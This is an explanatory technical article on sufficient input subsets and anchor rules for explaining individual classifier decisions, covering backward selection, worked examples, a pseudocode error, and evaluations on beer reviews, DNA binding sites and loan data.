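# Minimal sufficient input subsets: explaining single decisions of dense classifiers

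## What is a sufficient input subset?

A sufficient input subset (SIS) is a small part of an input that is enough on its own for a trained classifier to reach the same decision it reached on the whole input. The part might be four words of a review, a few dozen pixels of a photograph or one column of a loan application. The idea belongs to interpretability, the branch of machine learning that tries to explain the outputs of models, and it explains one decision at a time. The classifier can be complex. It may use every word or pixel it receives, and different ones for different inputs, as long as a small part of each input would have been enough.

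Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced the term in *What made you do this?*, and one of their examples is a beer review of about 170 words from the website BeerAdvocate. The reviewer describes a dark amber pour, calls the smell "phenomenal", lists vanilla, bourbon, maple syrup and toffee, and then covers flavour, finish and mouthfeel. A neural network that predicts aroma ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 gave this review at least 0.85, the researchers' threshold for a strongly positive prediction. They then looked for words that would keep the score at or above that threshold with the rest of the review blanked out. They found three groups, with no word position in common, each of which was enough on its own. Such groups can read oddly, and those from other reviews include "creme brulee decadent", "mango pineapple incredible" and "smell amazing wonderful".

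The idea grew out of work on text and rules. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola trained a network to pick out a rationale, a short passage that had to suffice for the prediction in place of the full text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) and *Anchors* (2018), developed if-then rules under which a classifier almost always gives the same prediction. Carter and colleagues (2018; conference version 2019) sought sufficient subsets for any existing classifier, without training a second network to choose the words.

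### Classifiers, features and masking

A classifier is a function that takes an input x = (x₁, …, x_p) with p features and returns a score for each class, often a probability. A feature is any indexed part of the input, such as a pixel, a word at a given position, or a column of a table. A feature can itself be a list of numbers (the beer-review network receives each word as 100 numbers), and p can vary, since some reviews are longer than others. Explaining one decision requires only the score behind that decision, written f(x). The beer network predicts a rating rather than a class, but a cut-off turns the rating into a decision, which is all the definition needs.

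A classifier is dense when its output can depend on every feature and no small fixed set of features is enough for all inputs. For example, one of the networks that Carter and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits takes an image of 784 pixels and connects every pixel to each of the 250 units in its first layer. That layer alone has 196,000 weights, and reading through them does not explain why the network classified a particular image as a 4.

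One response is to build sparse models instead, which use only a few features for everybody. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* that this is often more than people need. Someone who is refused a loan wants the reasons for that refusal, which can be few even if the model has many terms. They call this "decision sparsity", as opposed to model sparsity.

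To find out what a classifier does with part of an input, one has to put something in place of the rest, because most classifiers cannot accept an input with holes in it. Masking means replacing a feature's value with a stand-in for "missing", such as the average of that feature over the dataset; the choice of stand-in can affect the answer. If S is a set of feature indices, x_S denotes the input that keeps its original values on S and has the stand-in everywhere else. S is sufficient when

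f(x_S) ≥ τ

where τ, the threshold, is the score that counts as reaching the decision. In the beer example the network still receives a sequence of about 170 positions, but all except a handful hold one and the same average word.

The researcher sets the threshold τ. Carter and colleagues used 0.85 for a good aroma and 0.7 for the identity of a digit. The definition applies only when the full input meets the threshold. It also covers negative decisions if the inequality is reversed. For a bad aroma, they required a score of 0.45 or lower, and the subsets are often a single word, such as "awful" or "vomit". A decision has no such explanation if an input with every feature masked already meets the threshold, because the classifier then reaches that decision by default and no particular feature is responsible for it.

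### Minimal and smallest

The whole input is always sufficient, so sufficiency means little unless the subset must also be minimal. "Minimal" has two senses here. A sufficient subset is *subset-minimal* if none of its proper subsets is sufficient. It is a *smallest* sufficient subset if no other sufficient subset has fewer features. A smallest sufficient subset is always subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal one may not be smallest, even when the input has only three features.

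Sun and colleagues describe a loan applicant whom a model rates as a high credit risk. The applicant wants to borrow more than $10,000, rents a home and has no education beyond high school. The stand-in values come from a reference applicant with a loan of $5,000 to $10,000, a mortgage and a bachelor's degree, whom the model rates as a low risk. With three features, there are eight subsets to try.

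| Values kept from the applicant | Predicted risk | Status of the subset |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Not sufficient |
| Loan amount | High | Smallest sufficient subset |
| Renting | Low | Not sufficient |
| Education | Low | Not sufficient |
| Loan amount, renting | High | Sufficient, not minimal |
| Loan amount, education | High | Sufficient, not minimal |
| Renting, education | High | Subset-minimal, not smallest |
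| All three | High | Sufficient, not minimal |

Renting and education together guarantee the high-risk rating, but neither does alone, so the pair is subset-minimal. The smallest sufficient subset has only one input, the loan amount. The model computes x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃), where x₁ is the loan amount and x₂ and x₃ are renting and education. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) uses the same function to distinguish subset-minimal subsets from the smallest ones.

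Carter and colleagues are not quite consistent about what makes a subset minimal. In their introduction, they seek a subset with the fewest features, but their formal criterion, which defines an SIS, requires only that no proper subset be sufficient. A review with a seven-word SIS may therefore also contain a four-word one elsewhere.

Even subset-minimality is hard to check, because adding features can destroy sufficiency. The word "good" might clear the threshold for a positive review where "not good" would fall well short. A subset is therefore not necessarily minimal just because the score falls below the threshold when any single feature is removed, since removing two at once might bring it back up. With p features there are 2^p subsets, too many to try for a review or a photograph, so practical methods search step by step and give approximate answers.

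### Enough and needed

In the loan example, the large loan is sufficient for the high-risk rating but not necessary. If the amount drops to between $5,000 and $10,000 and nothing else changes, the model still rates the applicant as high risk, because renting and education are together enough for that rating. To change the outcome, the applicant has to change the loan and either the housing or the education. Bassan and colleagues use the term "contrastive reason" for a set of features that can change the prediction when altered, and "sufficient reason" for a set that fixes the prediction. Their sufficient reason is stricter than an SIS because it has to fix the prediction for every possible value of the other features, not just for one stand-in.

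Confusing the two can mislead people. An applicant who is told only that the loan was too large may well apply for a smaller one and get the same rating. The loan's size alone was enough to produce the rating, which is a true and useful explanation of the decision but poor advice on how to reverse it.

The beer review has the same structure. The score on the remaining text stayed at or above the 0.85 threshold after the researchers masked the first group of words, and again after they also masked the second. It fell below the threshold only after they had masked all three groups. The first group was therefore sufficient for a positive verdict but not necessary. Most of the reviews they examined had only one or two such groups.

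### Why not a heatmap?

A more familiar way to explain a decision is to give every feature an importance score and display the scores as colours in a heatmap. Two widely used methods are LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around the input, and integrated gradients, which accumulates the classifier's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a baseline input to the real one. Both methods rank the features but don't determine how many of the top-ranked ones are enough to produce the decision.

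The documentation of seqgra, a software package that includes the SIS method, gives a toy example. The input is (0.1, 10, 5), the score is the length of that vector, and masked features are set to zero. At a threshold of 1, the second feature is sufficient alone, and so is the third. At a threshold of 11, neither is sufficient alone, but together they give a score of about 11.2. Raising the threshold increases the number of features needed from one to two, even though the features and their ranking stay the same.

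Importance scores can also mislead when features are redundant. A simple way to measure importance is to mask one feature at a time and record how far the score falls. For the loan applicant, the rating never changes, so all three features get an importance of zero, although one of them alone could have determined the rating. Other scoring methods divide the credit differently, but they too have to represent "either of these would be enough" with one number per feature.

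Carter and colleagues measured how much this matters for aroma predictions. First they took the top-ranked words from each heatmap method, as many as there were in the corresponding SIS, and masked the rest. The scores often fell far below 0.85. Then they went down each ranking until the words did reach the threshold, and compared lengths:

| Source of the ranking | Median share of the review | Largest share |
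|---|---|---|
| SIS search | 3.9% | 17.3% |
| Masking one word at a time | 5.1% | 18.3% |
| LIME | 7.2% | 84.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7% | 89.7% |

Heatmap rankings typically needed twice as many words as SIS to form a sufficient subset, and in the worst cases they needed most of the review. The comparison favors SIS, which searches directly for short sufficient subsets, while the heatmap methods were built for something else. Masking one word at a time, the crudest of the rival methods, also comes fairly close to SIS. The results show that importance is a poor guide to sufficiency, not that heatmaps are wrong about importance.

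Ribeiro and colleagues also object that it is unclear which other inputs a LIME explanation applies to. For one sentence, LIME assigned the word "not" a positive influence on a sentiment prediction, and a reader might reasonably but wrongly assume the same of the next sentence. The pair "not bad" is safer to generalize from, because the two words together nearly guaranteed a positive prediction.

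A heatmap can show evidence both for and against a decision, but an SIS tends to leave out the evidence against it. Carter and colleagues prove that, for a linear model, a feature never enters a subset if its value lowers the score compared with the feature's average value. A reader who sees only "creme brulee decadent" can't tell whether the reviewer also complained.

### What the evidence has to answer

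The definition does not guarantee that sufficient subsets are small. A classifier could need half the pixels of every image to clear the threshold, and a list of that many pixels would explain very little. In the beer reviews, however, the median subset contains 3.9% of the words, or about seven words in a review of 170. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, report an average below 5% of the pixels for networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, even at a threshold of 0.99. These figures depend on the threshold, the mask and the search as well as on the classifier.

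A sufficient subset does not necessarily show what the classifier used. Carter, Jain and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which appeared in the pictures because dermatologists had measured lesions they already suspected were cancerous. They suggest that a sufficient subset could expose this fault if the ruler's pixels alone produced a confident diagnosis. That would be worth knowing, but the classifier made its original diagnosis from the whole photograph, including the lesion, while the test uses only the ruler surrounded by blank pixels. The 2018 paper says that a decision "can be unequivocally attributed" to the sufficient subsets. The definition establishes only that each subset would have been enough for the decision. Whether the classifier relied on that subset when it had the whole input has to be tested separately.

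## How does backward selection find the subsets?

Because trying every subset is infeasible, Carter and colleagues use backward selection. They start from the whole input and repeatedly mask the feature whose masking lowers the score least, until no features remain. The subset comes from the features masked last. Statisticians normally use backward selection to choose one set of variables for a whole dataset, but here it runs separately on each input, so the subsets for two reviews can contain entirely different words.

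The search looks for a collection of subsets S₁, …, S_K, no two of which share a feature. The collection should meet three criteria:

1. Each subset is sufficient.
2. Each subset is subset-minimal.
3. The remainder is insufficient, meaning that the score falls below τ once all the subsets are masked.

Carter and colleagues claim only that their method meets these criteria approximately. The weak point is minimality.

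### The three procedures

BackSelect orders the features. It masks each remaining feature in turn, records the classifier's score and restores the feature. It then permanently masks the feature whose absence left the highest score, and repeats this with the rest. Each permanently masked feature goes on top of a stack, so the last one masked is at the top.

**FindSIS** builds the subset by starting from a fully masked input. It takes features off the top of the stack one at a time and restores their values until the score reaches τ.

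**SIScollection** calls BackSelect and FindSIS, permanently masks the resulting subset, and repeats this on the remaining features. It stops when the model's output on those features falls below τ.

All three procedures need only the classifier's scores, so they work without extra training or access to its internals. The classifier can be a neural network, a decision tree or a model behind a paid interface.

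### A worked example

Take a classifier with four features and the score

f = max(0.9·x₁·x₂, 0.8·x₃)

The classifier ignores x₄. Every feature of the input has the value 1, masking sets a feature to 0, and τ is 0.7. If masking either of two features would leave the same score, BackSelect masks the one with the lower number. The full input scores 0.9, and the first run of BackSelect goes as follows.

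| Features left | Score if BackSelect masks each one | Feature masked |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1: 0.8; 2: 0.8; 3: 0.9; 4: 0.9 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 1: 0; 2: 0; 4: 0.9 | 4 |
| 1, 2 | 1: 0; 2: 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2: 0 | 2 |

FindSIS now restores the features in reverse order. Feature 2 alone scores 0, because x₁ and x₂ raise the score only when both are present. Adding feature 1 raises the score to 0.9, which meets the threshold, so S₁ = {1, 2}.

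SIScollection masks features 1 and 2. Features 3 and 4 still score 0.8 together, so the search continues. Masking feature 3 would leave a score of 0 and masking feature 4 would leave 0.8, so BackSelect masks 4 first and then 3. FindSIS restores feature 3, gets 0.8 and returns S₂ = {3}. Only feature 4 remains, and it scores 0, so the search ends.

The smallest sufficient subset is {3}, but the search found {1, 2} first because BackSelect compares scores, not subset sizes. At first, removing feature 3 leaves the score at 0.9, while removing feature 1 or 2 lowers it to 0.8. Carter and colleagues state that when a classifier takes the maximum over separate groups of features, the search returns the groups from highest score to lowest, provided that each group is sufficient and would stop being sufficient if it lost any feature. Finding the shortest explanation therefore requires looking through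 the whole collection, not just at S₁.

The example also shows a mistake in the published pseudocode. The last line returns S₁, …, S_{k−1}, which omits S_k, the subset that the search has just found. Here it would return only {1, 2}, and for an input with only one SIS it would return nothing. Carter and colleagues repeat the line in the supplement to their later work on photographs. The correct output is S₁, …, S_k, which is what the software produces. For its toy input at a threshold of 1, seqgra returns both subsets, whereas the published line would return only one.

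### What the search guarantees

Carter and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that dropping any single feature from a subset the method returns brings the score below τ. Let T_j be the last j features that BackSelect masked. FindSIS checks T₀ (the empty set), T₁, T₂ and so on, and returns the first one, T_ℓ, that reaches τ, so T_{ℓ−1} must have scored below τ. When BackSelect had only T_ℓ left unmasked, it tried masking each feature in T_ℓ and chose the one whose removal left the highest score, which produced T_{ℓ−1}. Removing any other feature left a score no higher than that, and so also below τ.

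The same reasoning applies to every later step of the sweep, where the best removal always left a score below τ. So none of the smaller subsets that BackSelect scored during that run was sufficient, which is the other half of Proposition 1.

Full minimality requires more, because a smaller sufficient subset may exist that the search never scored. Suppose a sentiment classifier reads a three-word review, "great not bad", and gives these scores (invented for the purpose):

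| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| great, not, bad | 0.9 |
| not, bad | 0.6 |
| great, bad | 0.4 |
| great, not | 0.3 |
| great | 0.8 |
| not | 0.2 |
| bad | 0.1 |

With τ at 0.7, BackSelect masks "great" first, because "not bad" is the highest-scoring pair, and keeps it masked in every later step. FindSIS then restores "not", "bad" and "great", in that order, and returns all three words. Dropping any one of them brings the score below the threshold, as Proposition 1 requires, but "great" alone would have been enough to reach it.

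This can happen only because the score is not monotone, meaning that adding a feature can lower it. If the score were monotone, Proposition 1 would imply full minimality. Any smaller subset lies inside one of the sets with a single feature missing, and since those sets all fail, their subsets would fail too. Bassan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for their own, stricter kind of explanation. A greedy search finds a subset-minimal explanation when the measure is monotone, but the measures for single decisions are not, and finding one is then computationally hard for several types of model and explanation. A better greedy rule is therefore unlikely to achieve full minimality in general.

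Carter and colleagues give examples of simple classifiers on which backward selection is guaranteed to work well. If the score rises with a weighted sum of the features, S₁ consists of the features with the largest contributions. No other subset of that size scores higher, so S₁ is a smallest sufficient subset. If the score is the minimum over several groups, all of which must be present, the method returns their union as a single SIS. Carter and colleagues concede that convenient assumptions such as convexity are inappropriate for trained models.

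Proposition 2 covers the third criterion, that the score is below τ after the whole collection is masked. Each round removes at least one feature, so the rounds must end, and the stopping rule ends them only when the score on the remaining features is below τ.

The collection can omit a value that matters to the decision, so Carter and colleagues' inference that the values responsible must lie within it is too strong. Suppose a classifier accepts an input when at least two of three features are present, so that the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} are all sufficient. If the search removes the lowest-numbered feature first when there is a tie, it returns {2, 3}, finds that feature 1 cannot reach the threshold alone, and stops. Feature 1 is then missing from the collection, although it matters as much as the other two. This happens because the subsets may not share features. If they could, however,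 the number of subsets per input could become too large to compute or read.

The search can also miss a sufficient subset when the remaining input as a whole scores below the threshold. If the words left are "not good", their score may be too low for the search to continue, even though "good" alone would pass. By the convention in seqgra's documentation, no part of an input counts as an SIS if the input starts below the threshold.

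### Why the search runs to the end

BackSelect could instead stop when the score first drops below τ and return the last set that passed. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes a search of this kind for the steps of a written chain of reasoning. The search deletes a step only if the remaining steps are still sufficient, and it ends when no such deletion exists. The result has the same single-item property as in Proposition 1, because the search would have deleted any step that could still be removed.

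Running BackSelect to the end can give a smaller subset than stopping when the score first drops below the threshold τ, because the score sometimes recovers. Carter and colleagues show this for a handwritten 9, with τ at 0.7. When they stopped at the first drop, they had a large patch of pixels on which the network gave the digit a probability of 0.700. When they continued masking, the probability dipped and then rose above the threshold again, and a much smaller set of pixels reached 0.704. The smaller set lies inside the larger one, because BackSelect only removes pixels. So the larger set was not minimal, even though removing any single pixel from it would have brought the probability below the threshold.

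FindSIS starts from the empty subset and works up through the order, so it finds the smallest passing set on the path before any larger one.

### Why not build the subset up from nothing?

Forward selection, the reverse of BackSelect, starts with every feature masked and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most. It works poorly when some features are useful only in combination. If τ in the worked example is raised to 0.85, {1, 2} is the only SIS. On a fully masked input, adding feature 1 or feature 2 alone does not raise the score, while adding feature 3 raises it to 0.8. Forward selection therefore adds feature 3 first and cannot remove it later, so after adding 1 and 2 it ends with {1, 2, 3}. Backward selection starts with 1 and 2 both present, so removing either one immediately lowers the score, and it returns {1, 2}.

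*Local and Global Model Interpretability via Backward Selection and Clustering* describes this advantage by saying that backward selection "preserves interaction between features". Backward selection does not always have the advantage. At the original threshold of 0.7, forward selection would find {3} in a single step, while backward selection finds the longer {1, 2} before {3}.

### Default decisions, ties and cost

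If the fully masked input already reaches a decision, that default decision has no SIS, but the pseudocode as written doesn't handle this case. FindSIS would return the empty set, SIScollection would mask nothing, and the loop would repeat on the same input forever. A program has to check the score of the fully masked input first, and seqgra's documentation advises users to make sure that this score is uninformative.

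The way ties are broken can change which features a reader sees. In their work on small photographs, Carter and colleagues noticed that the pixels kept for one network clustered along the bottom edge, and they suspected the tie-breaking rule. If the program numbers pixels from the top row down and masks the lowest number first, ties will favour keeping pixels at the bottom. To test this, they broke ties at random by adding tiny amounts of noise to the scores of 1,000 images, and repeated the procedure three times. The kept pixels were then closer to the centre. All the subsets were sufficient with or without the noise, so the position of an SIS can depend partly on the search as well as on the classifier.

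The main practical drawback of BackSelect is the number of classifier calls it needs. Masking the first of p features takes p calls, masking the next takes p − 1, and so on down to 1, for a total of p(p + 1)/2. A review of 170 words needs 14,535 calls, and a handwritten digit of 784 pixels needs 307,720. For k subsets, the number of calls grows in proportion to p²k, although later rounds need slightly fewer calls because they have fewer features to consider.

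The calls within one step don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can run them together, leaving about pk batches to run in sequence. Finding one subset took Carter and colleagues 30 to 60 seconds on photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. A photograph of 299 by 299 pixels would need about four billion calls, and they used a faster approximation for images of that size.

### Beer reviews

Carter and colleagues tested the method on networks that predict beer ratings from written reviews. They trained separate networks for aroma, appearance and palate, on 70,000 to 80,000 reviews each. The networks were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text word by word and carry forward information from earlier words. For the comparison, they took 994 reviews not used in training and kept those with a predicted rating of at least 0.85.

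SIS was again compared with integrated gradients, LIME and masking one word at a time. When every subset had to reach 0.85, FindSIS built the subsets for all the methods, so the methods differed only in how they ordered the words. In the equal-length tests, each of the other methods kept as many words as the median SIS for that review.

The supplement to the paper has the lengths needed to reach the threshold for appearance and palate, as shares of the review:

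| Source of the ranking | Appearance: median | Appearance: longest | Palate: median | Palate: longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backward selection | 2.6% | 10.6% | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| Masking one word at a time | 3.0% | 14.9% | 2.8% | 11.8% |
| LIME | 3.7% | 98.2% | 3.0% | 57.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 3.7% | 89.3% | 3.2% | 56.1% |

Backward selection has the lowest median subset length on both appearance and palate, but its lead is smaller than on aroma, where the heatmap rankings needed about twice as many words. For a typical review, LIME and integrated gradients needed about 40% more words than backward selection on appearance and 25% to 33% more on palate. The differences are largest in the worst cases, where a heatmap ranking could require nearly the entire review. Masking one word at a time never produced subsets that long, and on palate its longest subset was shorter than backward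 selection's.

Two details of the set-up probably made the heatmaps perform worse. Integrated gradients gives each word 100 numbers, one for each coordinate of its representation. Carter and colleagues added up their absolute values, which discards the sign. A word that strongly lowered the aroma rating could therefore rank as high as one that raised it, and FindSIS would add it to a subset meant to support a high rating. LIME measured the effect of deleting words, while the test replaced them with an average word. Keeping the signs and masking words the same way in LIME and the test might well have narrowed the gap.

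The researchers also tested how much each chosen word mattered by masking it alone in the full review. For aroma, masking a word in an SIS lowered the predicted rating by a median of 0.0112, compared with 0.0075 for words in LIME's subsets and 0.0068 for those in integrated gradients' subsets. Masking a word outside an SIS lowered it by a median of only 0.000015. Carter and colleagues conclude that the other methods' longer subsets contain more unnecessary words. For appearance, however, the medians for backward selection and integrated gradients were nearly identical, at 0.0183 and 0.0184.

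BackSelect also records the score at every step, and this record helps explain why the subsets are so short. In the aroma reviews, BackSelect generally began by masking the words that counted against a good rating. Masking more words then made little difference for many steps, and the score fell steeply only when the last few words were masked.

Subsets are longer for some text. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) reruns the SIS search on two other datasets. In film reviews from IMDB, the average subset contained 22.6% of the input and took about 15 seconds to find. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether one sentence follows from another, the average was 12.7%.

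In the rerun, subsets preserved the prediction 97.9% of the time for the film reviews but only 49.3% for the sentence pairs when a fixed mask replaced the other words. FindSIS returns only subsets that pass its own test, so the low figure for sentence pairs suggests that the check used a different mask or criterion from the search. A subset that is sufficient under one procedure may not be sufficient under another. A stricter standard requires the subset to fix the prediction whatever values the other features take. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reports that at most 25% of the explanations from SIS and from anchors met a formal standard of that kind.

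### DNA binding sites

A shorter subset is not necessarily a better one, and beer reviews have no known correct subsets to compare against. Carter and colleagues therefore turned to a problem where biologists know much of the answer. Transcription factors are proteins that attach to DNA and help switch genes on or off. Each one favours a short pattern of bases, called its motif, and the public database JASPAR lists many of these motifs.

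The researchers used 422 datasets, one for each binding experiment, with a median of 50,000 DNA sequences per dataset. Each sequence had 101 bases and a label for whether the factor bound to it. For each dataset, they trained a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors along the input. They set τ separately for each network so that only the top tenth of its test sequences qualified. To mask a base, they replaced it with equal weights of 0.25 on A, C, G and T, the usual code for an unknown base. Most sequences had a single SIS.

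They then aligned each subset R with the known motif M and measured the distance between them:

Div(R, M) = Σᵢ Σⱼ Rᵢ(j) · log( Rᵢ(j) / Mᵢ(j) )

Here i runs over positions and j over the four bases. Mᵢ(j) is the probability of base j at position i of the motif. Rᵢ(j) is 1 for a base that the subset keeps, 0 for the other three bases at that position, and 0.25 for all four if the position is masked.

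The distance is small only if a subset keeps the bases the motif favours, in the right positions, and few others. If a subset keeps a base that is rare in the motif, the term −log Mᵢ(j) is large. Masking a position where the motif strongly favours one base also adds to the distance. Keeping a base outside the motif adds log 4, while masking it adds nothing.

Subsets from backward selection were closer to the known motifs than those from every rival method, with p-values of 0.00001 or less across the 422 datasets. Subset length does not explain the difference, because integrated gradients, LIME and single-base masking each had a version with the same number of bases as the SIS. For one factor, the most common subsets were GCTGAGTCAT, which appeared 197 times, and ATGACTCAGC, which appeared 185 times and is the same site read from the opposite strand of the DNA. The search does not favour neighbouring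 bases, so the unbroken runs come from the network and the data.

This is the best 2019 evidence that the subsets can pick out something real. It rests on the assumption, stated by Carter and colleagues, that a network that predicts binding so accurately must reflect the biology. If a network had learned a shortcut instead, a faithful explanation would have scored badly because it revealed the shortcut.

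### Sentences chosen by people

The beer reviews allowed a comparison with human judgement. For the 994 held-out reviews, people had marked the sentences that described each aspect of the beer. Carter and colleagues took reviews in which both the real and the predicted aroma ratings were above the threshold, masked everything except the marked sentences, and recorded the change in the network's prediction:

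QHS = f(x_S) − f(x)

S is the set of words in the marked sentences, and QHS stands for the quality of human-selected sentences. QHS is near zero when these sentences preserve the prediction, and large and negative when the prediction depends on words outside them.

The results varied widely. For a hoppy harvest ale, the full review scored 0.900, and the marked sentences alone scored within 0.003 of that. For a brown ale with notes of honey and hazelnut, the full review scored 0.928, but the marked sentences scored only about 0.62, below the threshold of 0.85. In many reviews, the passage a person would cite for a good aroma was not enough to reach the threshold. Carter and colleagues suggest that the brown ale result may be a sign of overfitting, in which a network learns quirks of its training reviews.

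They also compared QHS with the overlap between each SIS and the marked sentences, and found a correlation of 0.491. The overlap was greater in reviews where the sentences people marked preserved the prediction. Some of that agreement is expected, since sentences that contain an SIS will usually be sufficient themselves. The correlation also accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. It supports the claim that the search finds words the network responds to, but it can't establish that the network uses the text in the same way people do, and in the brown ale review it clearly did not.

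## How do anchors turn a subset into a rule?

A sufficient input subset describes one input. The words "creme brulee decadent" may be enough for a high aroma rating in one review but not in another review that contains them. An anchor is an if-then rule meant to hold for other inputs too. A reader can use the rule "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the prediction is positive" to predict the classifier's output on a new review, and the prediction will almost always be correct.

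### Precision and coverage

Ribeiro and colleagues use the sentence "This movie is not bad", which an LSTM classified as positive. To find out whether "not" and "bad" are enough for that prediction, they generate similar sentences and see what the network does with them. D is the distribution of these perturbed inputs, z is one of them, and D(z|A) is the distribution of those that satisfy the rule A. The precision of the rule is

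prec(A) = E_{D(z|A)} [ 1 if f(x) = f(z), otherwise 0 ]

where f stands for the predicted class and not, as with an SIS, for a score. Precision is therefore the share of perturbed inputs satisfying the rule that receive the original prediction. The coverage of the rule, cov(A), is the share of all perturbed inputs to which it applies.

A rule that lists every word of the sentence has a precision of 1, but it applies to almost nothing else. Among the rules that are precise enough, Ribeiro and colleagues therefore look for the one that applies most widely:

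maximise cov(A) subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

They set τ to 0.95 and δ to 0.05. With τ at 0.95, up to 5% of the inputs under the rule may receive another prediction. Precision has to be estimated from a limited number of perturbed inputs, so δ caps the risk that sampling error leads to accepting a rule whose true precision is below τ.

Anchors do not assign an importance score to each word, so *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that do, treats them as a boundary case. The survey includes them because researchers often use them as a baseline.

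### The search

The search builds rules up from an empty one, in the opposite direction to backward selection. Each round has four steps:

1. Extend every rule kept so far by one condition that is true of the explained input.
2. Drop any extended rule whose coverage is no greater than that of the best anchor found so far. Adding conditions can only reduce coverage, so such a rule can never win.
3. Keep the B rules with the highest precision. Ribeiro and colleagues set B to 10.
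4. If a kept rule has a precision reliably above τ and more coverage than the best anchor so far, store it as the new best.

The search ends when no candidates are left. Keeping several rules at once, called beam search, reduces the harm from a poor first choice. "Bad" alone is a weak predictor of a positive review, so a search that kept only the best rule might drop it before trying it with "not". A beam of ten keeps all five one-word rules for "This movie is not bad" after the first round.

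Step 3 takes a lot of compute because each precision estimate requires many calls to the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull draws a perturbed input that satisfies the rule. The reward is 1 if the prediction stays the same.

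The bandit algorithm, KL-LUCB, keeps a lower and an upper confidence bound on the precision of each rule. It computes these bounds using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. To find the single best rule, it repeatedly draws one input for the rule with the highest estimated precision and one for whichever other rule has the highest upper bound. It stops when the second rule's upper bound is no more than ε = 0.1 above the first rule's lower bound. Clearly bad rules therefore need few calls to the classifier. The beam search uses a version that finds the ten best rules.

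A rule passes step 4 only if the lower confidence bound on its precision is above τ, which is 0.95 here. Suppose 48 of 50 sampled sentences containing "not" and "bad" come out positive. The estimate is 0.96, which is above τ. But a rule with a true precision of only 0.90 would get 48 or more agreements in 50 draws about 11% of the time, which exceeds the 5% risk set by δ. An exact binomial calculation puts the lower 95% bound at about 0.88, so the search keeps drawing until the lower bound rises above 0.95 or the upper bound falls below it. If the agreement rate stayed at 96%, this would take more than a thousand draws.

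Ribeiro and colleagues report that each explanation took a few seconds to a few minutes. *ReasonX* (2026), which takes its rules from a decision tree trained to imitate the classifier, is 10 to 100 times faster because it does not query the classifier again for every explanation. In the *ReasonX* tests on 100 inputs, raising the confidence required of anchors made the rules longer and reduced their coverage.

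### Where the perturbed inputs come from

Precision and coverage are both defined relative to D, and D is different for each kind of data.

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues replace the words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. This produces coherent sentences of the same length. For tables, they keep the columns named in the rule fixed and take all the other values from a single row of a validation dataset. Those values are consistent with one another but may conflict with the fixed ones.

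For images, Ribeiro and colleagues divide the picture into patches of similar pixels (superpixels), keep the patches named in the rule, and lay a different image over the rest. They concede that this distribution is "quite unrealistic". In one example, parts of a beagle appear under water, in the sky or joined to a human body, and the network still gives "beagle" a probability above 90%. In their 2016 paper, they argued that such collages give more robust explanations than grey or dark patches do. Even so, a precision of 0.95 on collages is weak evidence of how often the rule would hold for real photographs. In the 2018 paper, they also warn against comparing such explanations across images.

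Odd inputs can still expose a fault. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a photograph of a dog to a system that answers questions about pictures. When they asked what animal was featured, it answered "dog", and the anchor for that answer was the single word "What". It also answered "dog" when they asked what floor was featured.

*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022) found that the published software, by default, gives each word outside the rule a 1/2 chance of being replaced by the token "UNK", which differs from how the anchors paper describes generating text. The software also looks for the shortest precise rule instead of the one with the greatest coverage, which takes a lot of computation to find.

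With these defaults, the explanation can omit a necessary word. Suppose a classifier labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good", and the review contains "very" m times. The rule "good" fails only when "UNK" replaces every "very", so its precision is 1 − 2^(−m). With four copies of "very", the precision is 0.9375, which is too low, so the anchor has to include both words. With five copies, it is about 0.969, and "good" is enough alone. Lopardo and colleagues ran the software 100 times on each version and found that most anchors no longer included "very" after they added the fifth copy, although the classifier still required it.

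They also prove that, for linear classifiers, an idealised version of the search picks only words that favour the prediction. It ranks these words by their weight in the classifier multiplied by their rarity in the collection of texts, and takes them from the top until the rule is precise enough. The actual software came close to this ranking on hard cases, but when the classifier was very confident, many short rules were precise enough and the software chose among them more or less at random. The words in an anchor for an easy prediction therefore don't necessarily matter more than others in the text.

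### The 2018 tests

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested anchors on simulated users. They trained three classifiers on each of three tables: census records for predicting income, records of released prisoners for predicting re-arrest, and Lending Club loans. A simulated user took the explanation of one prediction and applied it to unseen inputs. With anchors, the user predicted only when the rule applied, and 93.4% to 99.7% of the predictions were right. A naive user of LIME, who applied each explanation to every input no matter how much it differed from the one explained, was right 65.7% to 81.0% of the time.

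Anchors had limited coverage, with an average anchor applying to between 1.1% and 28.6% of the test inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated a LIME user who predicted only above a certain probability, and tuned that cut-off on the test set until the precision matched that of anchors. This user had greater coverage than anchors in five of the nine combinations of table and classifier. Real users could not do such tuning, so the comparison favours LIME, but it shows that the narrowness of anchors is a real drawback. Choosing a set of anchors that overlap little increases coverage considerably, and ten well-chosen anchors covered about half of the inputs.

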